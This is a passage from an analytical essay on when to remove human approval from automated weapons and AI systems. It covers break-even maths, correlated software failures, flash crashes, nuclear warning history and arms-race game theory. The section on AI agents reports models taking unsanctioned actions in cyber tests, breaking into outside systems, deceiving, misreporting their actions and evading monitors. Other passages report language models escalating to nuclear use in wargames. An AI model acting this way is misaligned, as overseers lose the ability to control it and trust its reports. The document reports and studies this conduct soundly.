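*hqM* > (1 − *h*)*rF*

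The two sides are equal at a break-even share of *h* = *rF*/(*qM* + *rF*), which is 61 percent for the fleet. If the false alarms come from harmless drones instead of airliners, a mistaken shot does little more than waste an interceptor. Even if each such mistake is counted as the loss of one life, the break-even share falls to about 0.5 percent.

| What changes | *q* | *r* | *F* | Share of alarms that must be real |
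| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The fleet and the airliners | 0.5 | 0.8 | 290 | 61% |
| False alarms are drones | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.5% |
| The officer rarely catches a mistake | 0.5 | 0.2 | 290 | 28% |
| Approval causes little delay | 0.05 | 0.8 | 290 | 94% |
| A mistaken killing counts double | 0.5 | 0.8 | 580 | 76% |

The third row shows that poorly trained crews strengthen the case for autonomy, though a navy can also respond by training them better, which raises *r*. The last row assumes that killing passengers by mistake is worse than failing to save the same number of sailors from an enemy, which no test or exercise can settle.

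The rule compares automatic fire only with approval, and a veto may be better than either. Suppose supervisors with a veto respond too late to only 5 percent of real attacks and catch 40 percent of false alarms. When 70 percent of alarms are real, the average loss per alarm is about 122 lives with approval, 87 with automatic fire and 63 with a veto. These figures are guesses, and the veto loses its advantage if nobody can use it in time.

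### Peace, war and the average attack

The same equipment can need different rules in peace and war because the share of real alarms changes. Suppose a ship gets one false alarm a week. If it faces one real attack every ten years, about 0.2 percent of its alarms are real, and human approval is better even when the false alarms are drones rather than airliners. In a crisis with one real attack every ten weeks, 9 percent are real, and the ship should fire automatically at drones but ask a person about anything that might be an airliner. In a war with three attacks a week, 75 percent are real, and automatic fire is better for both.

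An officer who weighed risks in peacetime as if at war would treat most alarms as real when almost none were. A mistake in peacetime can also do more harm, because shooting down a neighbour's aircraft might start a war. But crews don't always know when peace has ended, as the attack on the USS Stark showed.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how accurately the system recognises friendly aircraft, as well as on how many are in the sky. In the earlier example of Patriot in Iraq, recognising 99.99 percent of friendly flights would have made about 69 percent of the alarms real. At 99.9 percent, there would have been 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so only 18 percent would have been real. The decision to keep human approval could depend on a difference in accuracy that small, which would be hard to measure before the war.

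*M* should be the average loss from an attack, but it is easy to use the worst case instead. In 1991 Iraq fired more than 80 Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia. They directly killed about 30 people, 28 of them in one barracks. Suppose the possible mistake is shooting down a friendly jet with two people aboard, and *q* and *r* have the same values as for the fleet. If every missile killed 28 people, automatic fire would be better whenever more than 10 percent of alarms were real. If the average were one death, more than 76 percent of alarms would have to be real.

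The US Army has since adopted different rules for different targets. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army's manual lets Patriot crews engage aircraft and cruise missiles only in manual mode, while they usually engage ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles automatically. This broadly fits the break-even rule, since ballistic missiles leave less time and few friendly objects fly like them. But the Army's rule protects a pilot only if the computer recognises the jet as an aircraft, and it had classified both of the jets that Patriots shot down in 2003 as missiles.

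### One fault in every copy

The break-even rule treats each alarm separately, but identical machines can all fail together. Suppose 100 air defence batteries each have a 1 percent chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is less than one in a million. If the failures come from a fault in the batteries' shared software, there is a 1 percent chance that all 100 fail that day. Both cases average one failure a day, but a country that can manage without one battery might lose a war if all 100 fail at once.

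In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew where the date line was, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

For weapons, Scharre recommends estimating the damage a fault could do before anyone corrects it. The damage depends on the weapon's speed, reach and ammunition, how long correction takes, and how many copies are in use. If a person must approve each shot, a faulty weapon may still fire at the wrong target once, but the operator can refuse the next shot. An autonomous weapon might keep firing until it runs out of ammunition. Human crews can also share mistakes, since an army can teach every crew the same bad habit,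 as it did with Patriot. But a crew that hears about another crew's mistake can become more careful within the hour.

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found that a technician had installed new trading software on only seven of the firm's eight servers. The new software reused a switch that had once turned on an old program, which was still on the eighth server. When the market opened, the old program began sending orders and could no longer detect when it had bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, it made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, involving about 397 million shares.

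Knight's staff had time to intervene, but they made the failure worse. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working, so those servers started running the old program too. Before the market opened, the firm's computers had also sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error, and nobody acted on them. Knight needed a $400 million rescue from investors, and another trading firm took it over the following year.

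Human approval of each trade would have prevented these losses, but it would also have ended Knight's business. A program that stopped trading when the firm's holdings passed a limit would have been a simpler safeguard, and the SEC faulted Knight for lacking adequate controls of this kind. Knight was losing roughly $10 million a minute, so an automatic cut-off would have helped far more than an alert supervisor who didn't understand the fault.

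The CrowdStrike outage affected far more machines. On 19 July 2024 the company sent its security program on Windows computers a small file describing new attacks to look for. The file required the program to check 21 pieces of information, but the program had only 20. When the program tried to read the missing one, Windows crashed, and many machines crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then the file had disabled about 8.5 million computers, according to Microsoft, and technicians had to repair many by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The insurance firm Parametrix estimated the direct losses of the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

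Some customers had chosen to wait before installing new versions of the program, but they still received the file because CrowdStrike sent such files to everyone at once to keep up with attackers. If it had sent the file to 1 percent of the machines and waited an hour, it might have disabled 85,000 computers instead of 8.5 million. The other 99 percent would have gone without the new protection for that hour. CrowdStrike later accepted some delay and began releasing these files in stages.

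Both failures came from ordinary software doing exactly what its instructions required. Neither involved a weapon or an AI that made its own plans, so they are evidence about copying and speed but can't be used to estimate the error rate of newer systems.

### Provoked errors and short records

An enemy can also change the share of alarms that are real. In the war with three attacks and one false alarm a week, automatic fire was better. If the enemy made three more airliners a week look like attackers, only 43 percent of the alarms would be real, and human approval would again be better. Scharre calls one version of this "behavioral hacking", exploiting a machine's predictable behaviour to trick it into a particular action. He also describes an experiment in which a neural network identified patterns resembling static as animals or other objects with more than 99.6 percent confidence.

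That experiment is more than ten years old, and AI has become harder to trick in some ways. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists *jailbreaks*, inputs that trick a model into breaking its rules, much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. An enemy can also exploit people, for example by flooding officers with false alarms, which can slow their response to the real ones. That raises *q* and strengthens the case for automation. The possibility of tricks therefore doesn't always favour keeping human approval, but it does mean that a figure from peacetime tests may not stay accurate for long after the enemy starts looking for weaknesses.

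A short record is also poor evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. If a system handles 1,000 alarms without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333, since a system with that rate would get through 1,000 alarms safely about 5 percent of the time. If the disaster were a war that killed a million people, that rate would mean an average of about 3,000 deaths per alarm, ten times the loss of a ship. The record is also useful only if future alarms resemble past ones. New conditions can expose new faults, as when the F-22's computers failed while the aircraft were crossing the International Date Line.

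### How well AI agents keep to their instructions

The rule also assumes that the machine does nothing until there is an alarm. But an AI agent with wide access to computer systems can do harm without an alarm if it goes beyond its instructions. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute documented 19 unsanctioned actions by models from Anthropic and OpenAI during cybersecurity tests. These actions included attempts to create fake online identities and put malicious code into a public software project. During a test, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

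Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking part in simulated attacks, without the usual safeguards against hacking. They were told they had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Human error was therefore partly to blame, though a more cautious agent might have stopped when its targets began to look real.

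Anthropic's search for such cases shows how easily a developer can miss rare failures. Its first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four incidents, but it left out a group of transcripts containing the fourth, which had happened in January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Dividing four by 481 million would give a reassuring but nearly meaningless rate, because a model can break into a real system only if it is connected to one.

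In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond the original request without checking back (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that it also did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions.

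An agent that exceeds its scope gives a supervisor more mistakes to catch, and one that misreports its actions makes them harder to catch. Newer models are not always worse, however. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, that model was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to respect safety restrictions, but its written reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, and it could sometimes evade monitors under adversarial conditions. A general using such a model might see fewer violations but be less able to tell when one had happened.

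Anthropic argued in its August 2026 risk report that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR, a group that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, less because of their training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

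The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though METR says nothing was redacted and the conclusions did not change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models' abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they grow. If the risk is low mainly because the models are weak, last year's good record is weak evidence about next year's model. Hegseth's 30-day target for adopting new models leaves little time to find out whether they are as safe as the old ones.

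The evidence about agents counts mostly against the broad version of the argument, because missile defence software that only predicts a missile's path can't create a fake identity.

OpenAI has also accepted delay while competing with other developers. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused some of its training for two weeks to improve security and monitoring, and it held back one large training run until 28 August. Losing two weeks to a competitor harms a company much less than firing two seconds late harms a ship. But Hegseth's sentence was mainly about decisions to put new models into service, which are much more like the company's decision than the ship's.

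### The victims of delay

People who favour faster adoption can reply that the attention to accidents is one-sided. When a machine shoots down an airliner, the victims are known and an inquiry can find someone to blame. But most people blame the enemy if a missile gets through because a better defence was still awaiting approval, and nobody can be sure which of the dead that defence would have saved. The people an automatic defence does save are just as hard to identify. An official who fears blame will therefore tend to delay approval, even if the delay causes more deaths than it prevents.

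The Scud attack on a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, is a rare case in which investigators could trace deaths to a delay. The missile killed 28 American soldiers on 25 February 1991, and the Patriot battery that should have defended them never fired. Congress's auditors found that the battery's computer measured time with a tiny error that grew the longer it ran. After about 100 hours the error was a third of a second, so the computer looked for the incoming missile almost 700 metres from where it should have. Israeli users had reported the problem two weeks earlier, and the Army had finished corrected software on 16 February, but it didn't reach Dhahran until 26 February, the day after the attack.

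This supports Hegseth's view that slow adoption can be deadly. But the Army's own machine also failed, and every battery running the same software had the same fault. Removing human approval would not have helped, because the computer never presented a target for anyone to approve. Four days before the attack, the Army warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could cause errors, but it did not tell them how long was too long. Restarting the computer, which took about a minute, would have reset the clock.

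## What happens when both sides automate

In the break-even rule, the harm from a mistaken shot includes only the people it kills. But if the other side has automated too, its machines may fire back, and one's own machines may then respond. Escalation like this, where automated systems react to each other before people can intervene, is called a *flash war*. No known war has started this way, so the evidence comes from a market crash, simulations and the history of nuclear warning.

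### Two rules that are safe only apart

In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two booksellers on Amazon were each asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller's software set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other's software set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's, perhaps because that seller didn't own the book and would have to buy a copy if someone ordered it. Either rule would be harmless if the other seller's price stayed fixed, but together they multiplied the price by about 1.27 a day, or elevenfold in ten days, until it peaked at more than $23 million.

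Weapons could interact in a similar way. Suppose a country's coastal battery points its targeting radar at any aircraft that comes within 50 km, and its neighbour's patrol drones fire at any radar that locks onto them. Each system can operate safely apart from the other, but when they meet, the drone fires at the radar and the battery fires back at every drone in range. Both have followed their rules, and each government can point to records as evidence that the other side started it.

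The two countries could discover this problem by testing their systems together, but each would need the other's software. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) argues that governments are highly unlikely to share the code of an automated nuclear system because an enemy might find a weakness in it. The same fear presumably applies to other weapons. A country can still test its system against its best guess at the rival's, but the rival's next update may make that guess wrong.

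### The crash of 6 May 2010

The best-documented case of machines reacting badly to each other occurred in the American markets on 6 May 2010, when investors were already nervous about Greek debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, standing offers to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, had fallen from nearly $6 billion that morning to $2.65 billion. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed what happened next in a report, which MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises at length.

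At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell at 9 percent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The sale took 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same size, in which the company used human traders as well as software that took account of price, had taken more than five hours.

High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts, but they rarely hold much for long. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and traded nearly 140,000 in all. The higher volume made the fund's program sell faster. For example, if firms pass the same 1,000 contracts back and forth ten times, they add 10,000 to the volume, and a program that sells 9 percent of volume will sell 900 more, even though no new buyer wants to keep them. The price fell about 3 percent in four minutes.

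In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price dropped another 1.7 percent. Offers to buy fell to about $58 million, less than 1 percent of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The exchange had designed it to stop chains of automatic orders from moving the E-mini's price by more than six index points, as Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues explain in *The Flash Crash*. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction, and the price steadied and recovered, even though the fund's program kept selling until about 2:51.

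Some individual shares fell much further. Many firms' trading systems had their own automatic pauses, and when a lot of them stopped at about the same time, buyers disappeared. Some sell orders met only one-cent placeholder bids, which market makers had left to meet their duty to quote a price. Accenture's shares went from about $40 to one cent and back within four minutes. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in Accenture and two other companies, but according to CME Group, which owns the Chicago exchange, orders moved to other venues and the prices kept falling there. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent away from those before the crash.

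People still disagree about what caused the crash. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), Waddell & Reed, the company that reporters identified as the seller, said it was one of perhaps 250 firms trading the contract that day. In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, of contributing to the crash by spoofing. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin analysed the order data millisecond by millisecond in *The Flash Crash* (2016). They thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash, because orders as far from the current price as his had almost no effect on later prices. They found that a large, badly executed sale in a nervous market was enough to explain it. Sarao later pleaded guilty to spoofing, but his plea doesn't settle whether the spoofing caused the crash.

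Kirilenko and colleagues compared the crash with the three previous days and found that high-frequency traders responded to price changes in the same way throughout, so there is no sign that their programs malfunctioned. These traders and slower middlemen together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. Testing any one of the high-frequency programs on an ordinary day would probably have found nothing wrong.

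It is also unclear whether the pause ended the crash. Aldrich and colleagues found that reports of trades in a large index fund arrived later and later as prices fell. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reports began to be marked as late, and the recovery began immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could tell which prices were out of date. If the pause did end the crash, that supports setting limits in advance, because nobody could have assessed the market and stopped trading in those last 15 seconds.

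### War has no exchange

White imagines the same thing happening in a crisis between nuclear-armed states. A faulty sensor or a planted signal leads one side's software to predict an attack with high confidence and strike first. This triggers the other side's automatic response, and the two states are at war before their leaders know there is a crisis.

The Chicago exchange could stop every trader in the E-mini at once, but a government at war can pause only its own machines. Pausing them might stop the escalation, since this kind of escalation needs both sides, but it would leave the government's forces exposed if the attack was real. Each side would therefore prefer the other to pause first. The two sides also have no shared rule for when fighting has gone too far, and they can't reverse losses such as a sunk ship.

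A flash war would be slower than a flash crash in some ways. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in a second, but a drone has to fly to its target and a battery runs out of missiles. Two automated border forces might fire everything they had within a few minutes and then stop, which would give ministers time to decide what to do next. The danger is greater if the first exchange destroys something a government can't do without, such as its early-warning satellites, or if the fighting is in computer networks, where an attack has no flight time and needs no ammunition.

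### Wargames and simulated crises

RAND, an American research organisation, included autonomous systems in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players set their machines to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the machines' speed led to unintended escalation. The researchers also concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. They called the work exploratory, and one wargame can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

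Other researchers have replaced the players with language models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put models in charge of invented countries. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear superpowers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from 30 moves that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once, but no model chose any of the eight moves that involved a concession, even when it was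 losing.

Payne's simulation occasionally replaced a model's move with a more aggressive one, and the opponent couldn't tell that this was an accident. Twice, such an accident turned an already extreme move by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war. Deadlines also seemed to make GPT-5.2 more aggressive, as it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

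Jensen and colleagues got much lower figures by asking eight models separate questions instead of playing out a crisis, collecting about 380,000 answers. On the escalation questions, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of answers, though they chose nuclear threats in 8 to 22 percent. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a model that almost never uses nuclear weapons in a single answer may use them often in a contest with another model. This fits the worry about systems that look safe alone. But Payne's games also had a winner and a loser, which could explain the difference.

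League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that escalation depends mostly on the models' goals. They work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. While the models set their own goals, they avoided war, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the game went nuclear. Because they ran each version only a few times, and their players could write their own moves instead of picking from a list as Payne's did, League and Dawson don't claim to have found the cause of the different results.

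Simulations like these can help show what makes a model escalate. They can't give the odds of a real nuclear war, because there has never been a war between nuclear-armed machines to compare them with. Running the same game a thousand times only measures the same model more precisely. The games also pause until each model answers, so they test its judgement but not the effect of its speed.

When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers agreed only 43 percent of the time. Even a country with a copy of its rival's model might therefore be unable to predict what the rival's machine would do.

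### Petrov, Perimeter and an American dead hand

A mistaken response to a nuclear warning could kill more people than any other error, and leaders may have only minutes to decide. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that five American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on watch, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, and he was right. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more missiles, and that ground radar had not confirmed the five. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the warning. That is hard to know, because his superiors would still have had to decide whether to retaliate.

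An engineer could program a computer to apply both of Petrov's reasons, but only if the engineer had thought of them first. Horowitz points out that software for detecting nuclear attacks would have to learn from simulated ones, which makes unexpected errors more likely. Every warning so far of a nuclear attack on a nuclear power has been false, and automatic retaliation would have been wrong each time.

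The Soviet Union nevertheless developed a partly automatic system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Accounts of how it worked conflict, and Horowitz notes doubts about whether it was ever fully in service. In most accounts, it would look for signs of a nuclear attack and then try to contact the General Staff. If nobody answered, it would pass the authority to launch to lower-ranking officers and fire rockets that broadcast the order. A person would still have had a part in the decision.

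Perimeter may even have made a false alarm less dangerous. A leader who is sure that the country can retaliate after a first strike can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real, while one who expects to lose that ability has a reason to launch at once.

In 2019 the American defence analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand", an AI system that would carry out responses chosen in advance. They feared that faster and stealthier missiles would leave a president too little time to respond. Jack Shanahan, the general who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, was enthusiastic about military AI but said soon afterwards that he would pause at using it in nuclear command.

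Schwartz and Horowitz also oppose automatic launch, because the system could malfunction, an enemy could hack it, or people could trust it too much. They would instead make nuclear forces harder to destroy. The United States already keeps many of its warheads on submarines that are very hard to find, so its retaliation doesn't need to start within minutes. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that a submarine still needs an order, and that an attack on Washington might kill everyone entitled to give it. A president could address this serious problem by giving surviving officers authority in advance, without letting a machine decide.

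If two rivals both had automatic launch, each one's safety would also depend on the other's software. If each system had a one in 1,000 chance of launching by mistake in any year, the chance that at least one would do so over 50 years would be almost 10 percent, compared with about 5 percent for a single system. The other system, working as designed, would then retaliate against a real attack.

### Whether an automatic response can steady a crisis

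Horowitz doesn't think automation always makes a crisis more dangerous. Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* retells his alternative version of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, in which the American ships blockading Cuba automatically fire at any Soviet ship that breaks the blockade. If Soviet leaders know this, they can't hope that President Kennedy will lose his nerve, and they can avoid a fight by turning back. Writers in War on the Rocks describe the same logic for automatic nuclear retaliation, where a clearly announced response would make the enemy less likely to misjudge what will happen.

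The threat deters only if the other side believes it. The US Navy could show Soviet observers a gun, but it would struggle to prove what the software would do. A government that wants deterrence without the risk also has a strong incentive to bluff. The Soviet Union could also have sent autonomous ships of its own. If each side then learned of the other's commitment too late, neither could back down.

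Some evidence suggests that automatic threats can influence people. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imaginary Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia threatened a nuclear attack if NATO intervened. They told a random subset of respondents that the attack would be automatic. This made the public 13 percentage points more likely to believe that Russia would carry out the threat. It made the politicians nine points more likely to support backing down, although on average they didn't find the threat more believable. In this example, the automatic threat helps the invader. The researchers also told respondents that the automatic system existed, whereas a real government would have to prove it.

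The real blockade of Cuba also shows the value of being able to make an exception. On 25 October 1962 the Soviet tanker *Bucharest* reached the blockade line. Kennedy let it through without a search, partly to give Khrushchev more time to think. A weapon programmed to fire at any Soviet ship that crossed the line would have fired at the *Bucharest*. The Navy could have added an exception for tankers, but someone would have had to think of it before the ship arrived.

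## When matching a rival's autonomy is the best reply

People who want to remove human approval often say that a fast rival would *force* them to. But each country decides whether its own machines must ask a human before they fire. A rival can only make keeping approval a worse option than removing it, much as a robber who says "your money or your life" leaves the victim free to refuse. So "force" has to mean that removing approval is the *best reply*, the choice that leaves a country best off given what its rival has chosen. A simple game shows when that is true.

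### Four versions of the contest

Suppose two countries each decide whether to keep human approval for some task or remove it, and each scores 0 if both keep it. Let *g* be the gain from being the only fast side and *l* the loss from being the only slow one. Let *a* be the expected harm from accidents to each side that automates, and *e* the extra harm to each when both automate, for example because their machines react to each other.

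A country that removes approval alone scores *g* − *a*, and its slow rival scores −*l*. If both remove it, neither is faster, and each scores −(*a* + *e*). Removing approval is therefore the best reply to a slow rival when *g* > *a*, and to a fast rival when *l* > *a* + *e*.

There is too little evidence on accidents and on escalation between machines to estimate real values, so this example sets *a* to 2 and *e* to 3. Removing approval is then the best reply to a slow rival if *g* is above 2, and to a fast rival if *l* is above 5.

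| Game | *g* | *l* | Score for the only fast side | Score for the only slow side | Score for each if both automate | Stable result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 10 | 10 | 8 | −10 | −5 | Both automate |
| Stag hunt | 1 | 10 | −1 | −10 | −5 | Both automate, or neither does |
| Chicken | 10 | 4 | 8 | −4 | −5 | One automates |
| Harmony | 1 | 4 | −1 | −4 | −5 | Neither automates |

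In the *prisoner's dilemma*, removing approval is better whatever the rival does. Both countries remove it and get −5, though both would have preferred 0. The two trading firms that each bought a faster link were in this position.

The *stag hunt* takes its name from a story by Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Each hunter prefers the stag and would leave only for fear that someone else will. Here, a country that automates alone scores −1, so neither wants to go first. But if its rival has already automated, a country does better to automate too (−5) than to stay slow (−10). Reassurance can work in this game because neither side gains by cheating.

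In *Chicken*, a country whose rival has automated loses 4 by staying slow and 5 by matching. A country that learns its rival has removed human approval therefore has a reason to keep its own. The danger arises before either has automated, when each country wants to be the only one that does. Two navies that patrol the same strait might each announce that their drones will fire automatically, hoping the other will stay away. If both follow through, each loses 5.

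In the game of *harmony*, each side does better by keeping human approval, whatever its rival does. Two armies working through long lists of target buildings might be an example, since neither gains much by striking a building an hour sooner.

### A large loss is not enough

The usual argument for matching shows only that *l*, the loss from being the only slow side, is large. The Cipher Brief essayist's warning that full human control guarantees defeat, for example, is about this loss. But *l* is 10 in both the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and a country whose rival still requires approval should drop its own in the prisoner's dilemma and keep it in the stag hunt. The two games differ in *g*, which advocates of matching rarely estimate.

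Matching a fast rival may not be the best reply even when *l* is large. If both sides automated the launch of nuclear weapons, the extra danger might be as great as the danger of being slow. If *l* is 10, *a* is 2 and *e* is 9, staying slow results in a loss of 10 and matching results in a loss of 11.

The word "forced" fits the stag hunt best, because there a country would have kept approval if its rival had. In the prisoner's dilemma it would have removed approval anyway, so the rival's behaviour isn't the whole reason. One could ask an advocate whether they would keep human approval if they were certain that the other side would. An advocate who says no is relying on *g* as well as *l*. *The Hobbesian Trap* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2011) traces these two motives, greed and fear, back to Thucydides, who listed them with honour as causes of war.

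The argument is strongest when the two countries have different payoffs. Frank Kendall expected some adversaries to worry less about killing civilians. Suppose that such a rival is otherwise in a stag hunt but counts its own accidents at 0.5 instead of 2. Since *g* is 1, it will automate whatever the other country does, so reassuring it won't help. A more careful country that loses 10 by staying slow should match it, even though both end up worse off than if neither had automated.

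Planners can easily leave the peaceful outcome out of the comparison. In 1903 a British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson considered a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that building was, on balance, the better choice. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) pointed out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build. Including it would have shown that the two governments had a reason to talk, though it would not have proved that Britain should wait, because Russia might have built anyway.

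### Schelling's burglar

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) asked whether fear alone could make two sides attack each other. A man hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Each further round of "he thinks I think" seems to make shooting more likely.

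Schelling's first model led to a different result. He scored peace as 1, a successful surprise attack as *h*, being the victim of one as −*h*, and a simultaneous attack as 0. He also gave each side some chance of attacking irrationally or by mistake, and assumed that both sides knew these chances. Two rational players hold back as long as each chance is below 1 − *h*. This limit is 50 percent if a successful surprise attack is worth half as much as peace, and 10 percent if it is worth nine-tenths as much. Fear makes both sides attack when the chances are above the limit, but below it the only danger is the original chance of an irrational or mistaken attack.

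He did find a spiral when he gave each side an imperfect warning system. A country that demands less evidence before it fires will miss fewer real attacks but react to more false alarms. Its rival, now at greater risk of a mistaken attack, demands less evidence too, which gives the first country a reason to lower its standard again. The standards may settle or keep falling, depending on how strongly each side reacts. Even if they settle, both sides would be safer if both had kept stricter standards.

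Removing an officer who catches false alarms has much the same effect as lowering the standard of evidence for firing. It also makes the rival quicker to fire, so a country that estimates the harm from its own accidents while assuming the rival's behaviour won't change will underestimate the danger.

Schelling therefore suggested that a country might gain by paying for its rival's warning system. He compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on the same vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it, since otherwise they can't do business. He added that some improvements in warning could make things worse, and that neither side could easily see how much evidence the other needed before firing.

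In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling wrote about the "premium on haste", the advantage a side gets from acting quickly if war comes. Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation is one in which each side thinks it* (2026) reprints his account of 1914. Railways could bring an army to the border within days, so the country that mobilised first had an advantage. Russia could not fully mobilise as a precaution against Germany without threatening Germany, and mobilising only against Austria would have left Russia exposed. In the four-case game, the railways raised both *g* and *l*, which gave governments that might have waited reasons to hurry.

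### The security dilemma

The *security dilemma* is that many of the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis used the stag hunt, the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken to work out when states could cooperate despite it. They are more likely to cooperate when being exploited would do them little harm, when exploiting the other would gain them little, and when each expects the other to cooperate. Increasing the gains from peace or the harm from a breakdown also helps, up to a point. If a breakdown becomes the worst outcome for both, the game turns into Chicken, and each side may try to win by convincing the other that it will never back down.

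Governments make the dilemma worse when they assume that everyone knows their intentions are peaceful. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American secretary of state, told senators that any nation feeling threatened by the NATO treaty should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". On that view, any precaution a rival takes proves that it is planning aggression. A government that removes human approval purely for defence could make the same mistake when its rival removes it too.

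Jervis thought the opposite mistake could be just as dangerous. In the 1930s Britain treated Hitler as if he had limited grievances that a fairer settlement could satisfy. In the game's terms, Britain offered reassurance to a rival with a very large *g*.

A decade later, Jervis, in *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation*, criticised work of this kind for taking states' preferences as given, without asking how often states face a prisoner's dilemma. The same objection applies to the four cases. A government can use the game to work out what follows from *g*, *l*, *a* and *e*, but not to find their values, so two officials who agree about the logic may still disagree completely about what to do.

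### A race in which caution costs speed

In the four-case game a country either keeps approval or removes it, but *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) lets competitors choose any level of caution. It models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

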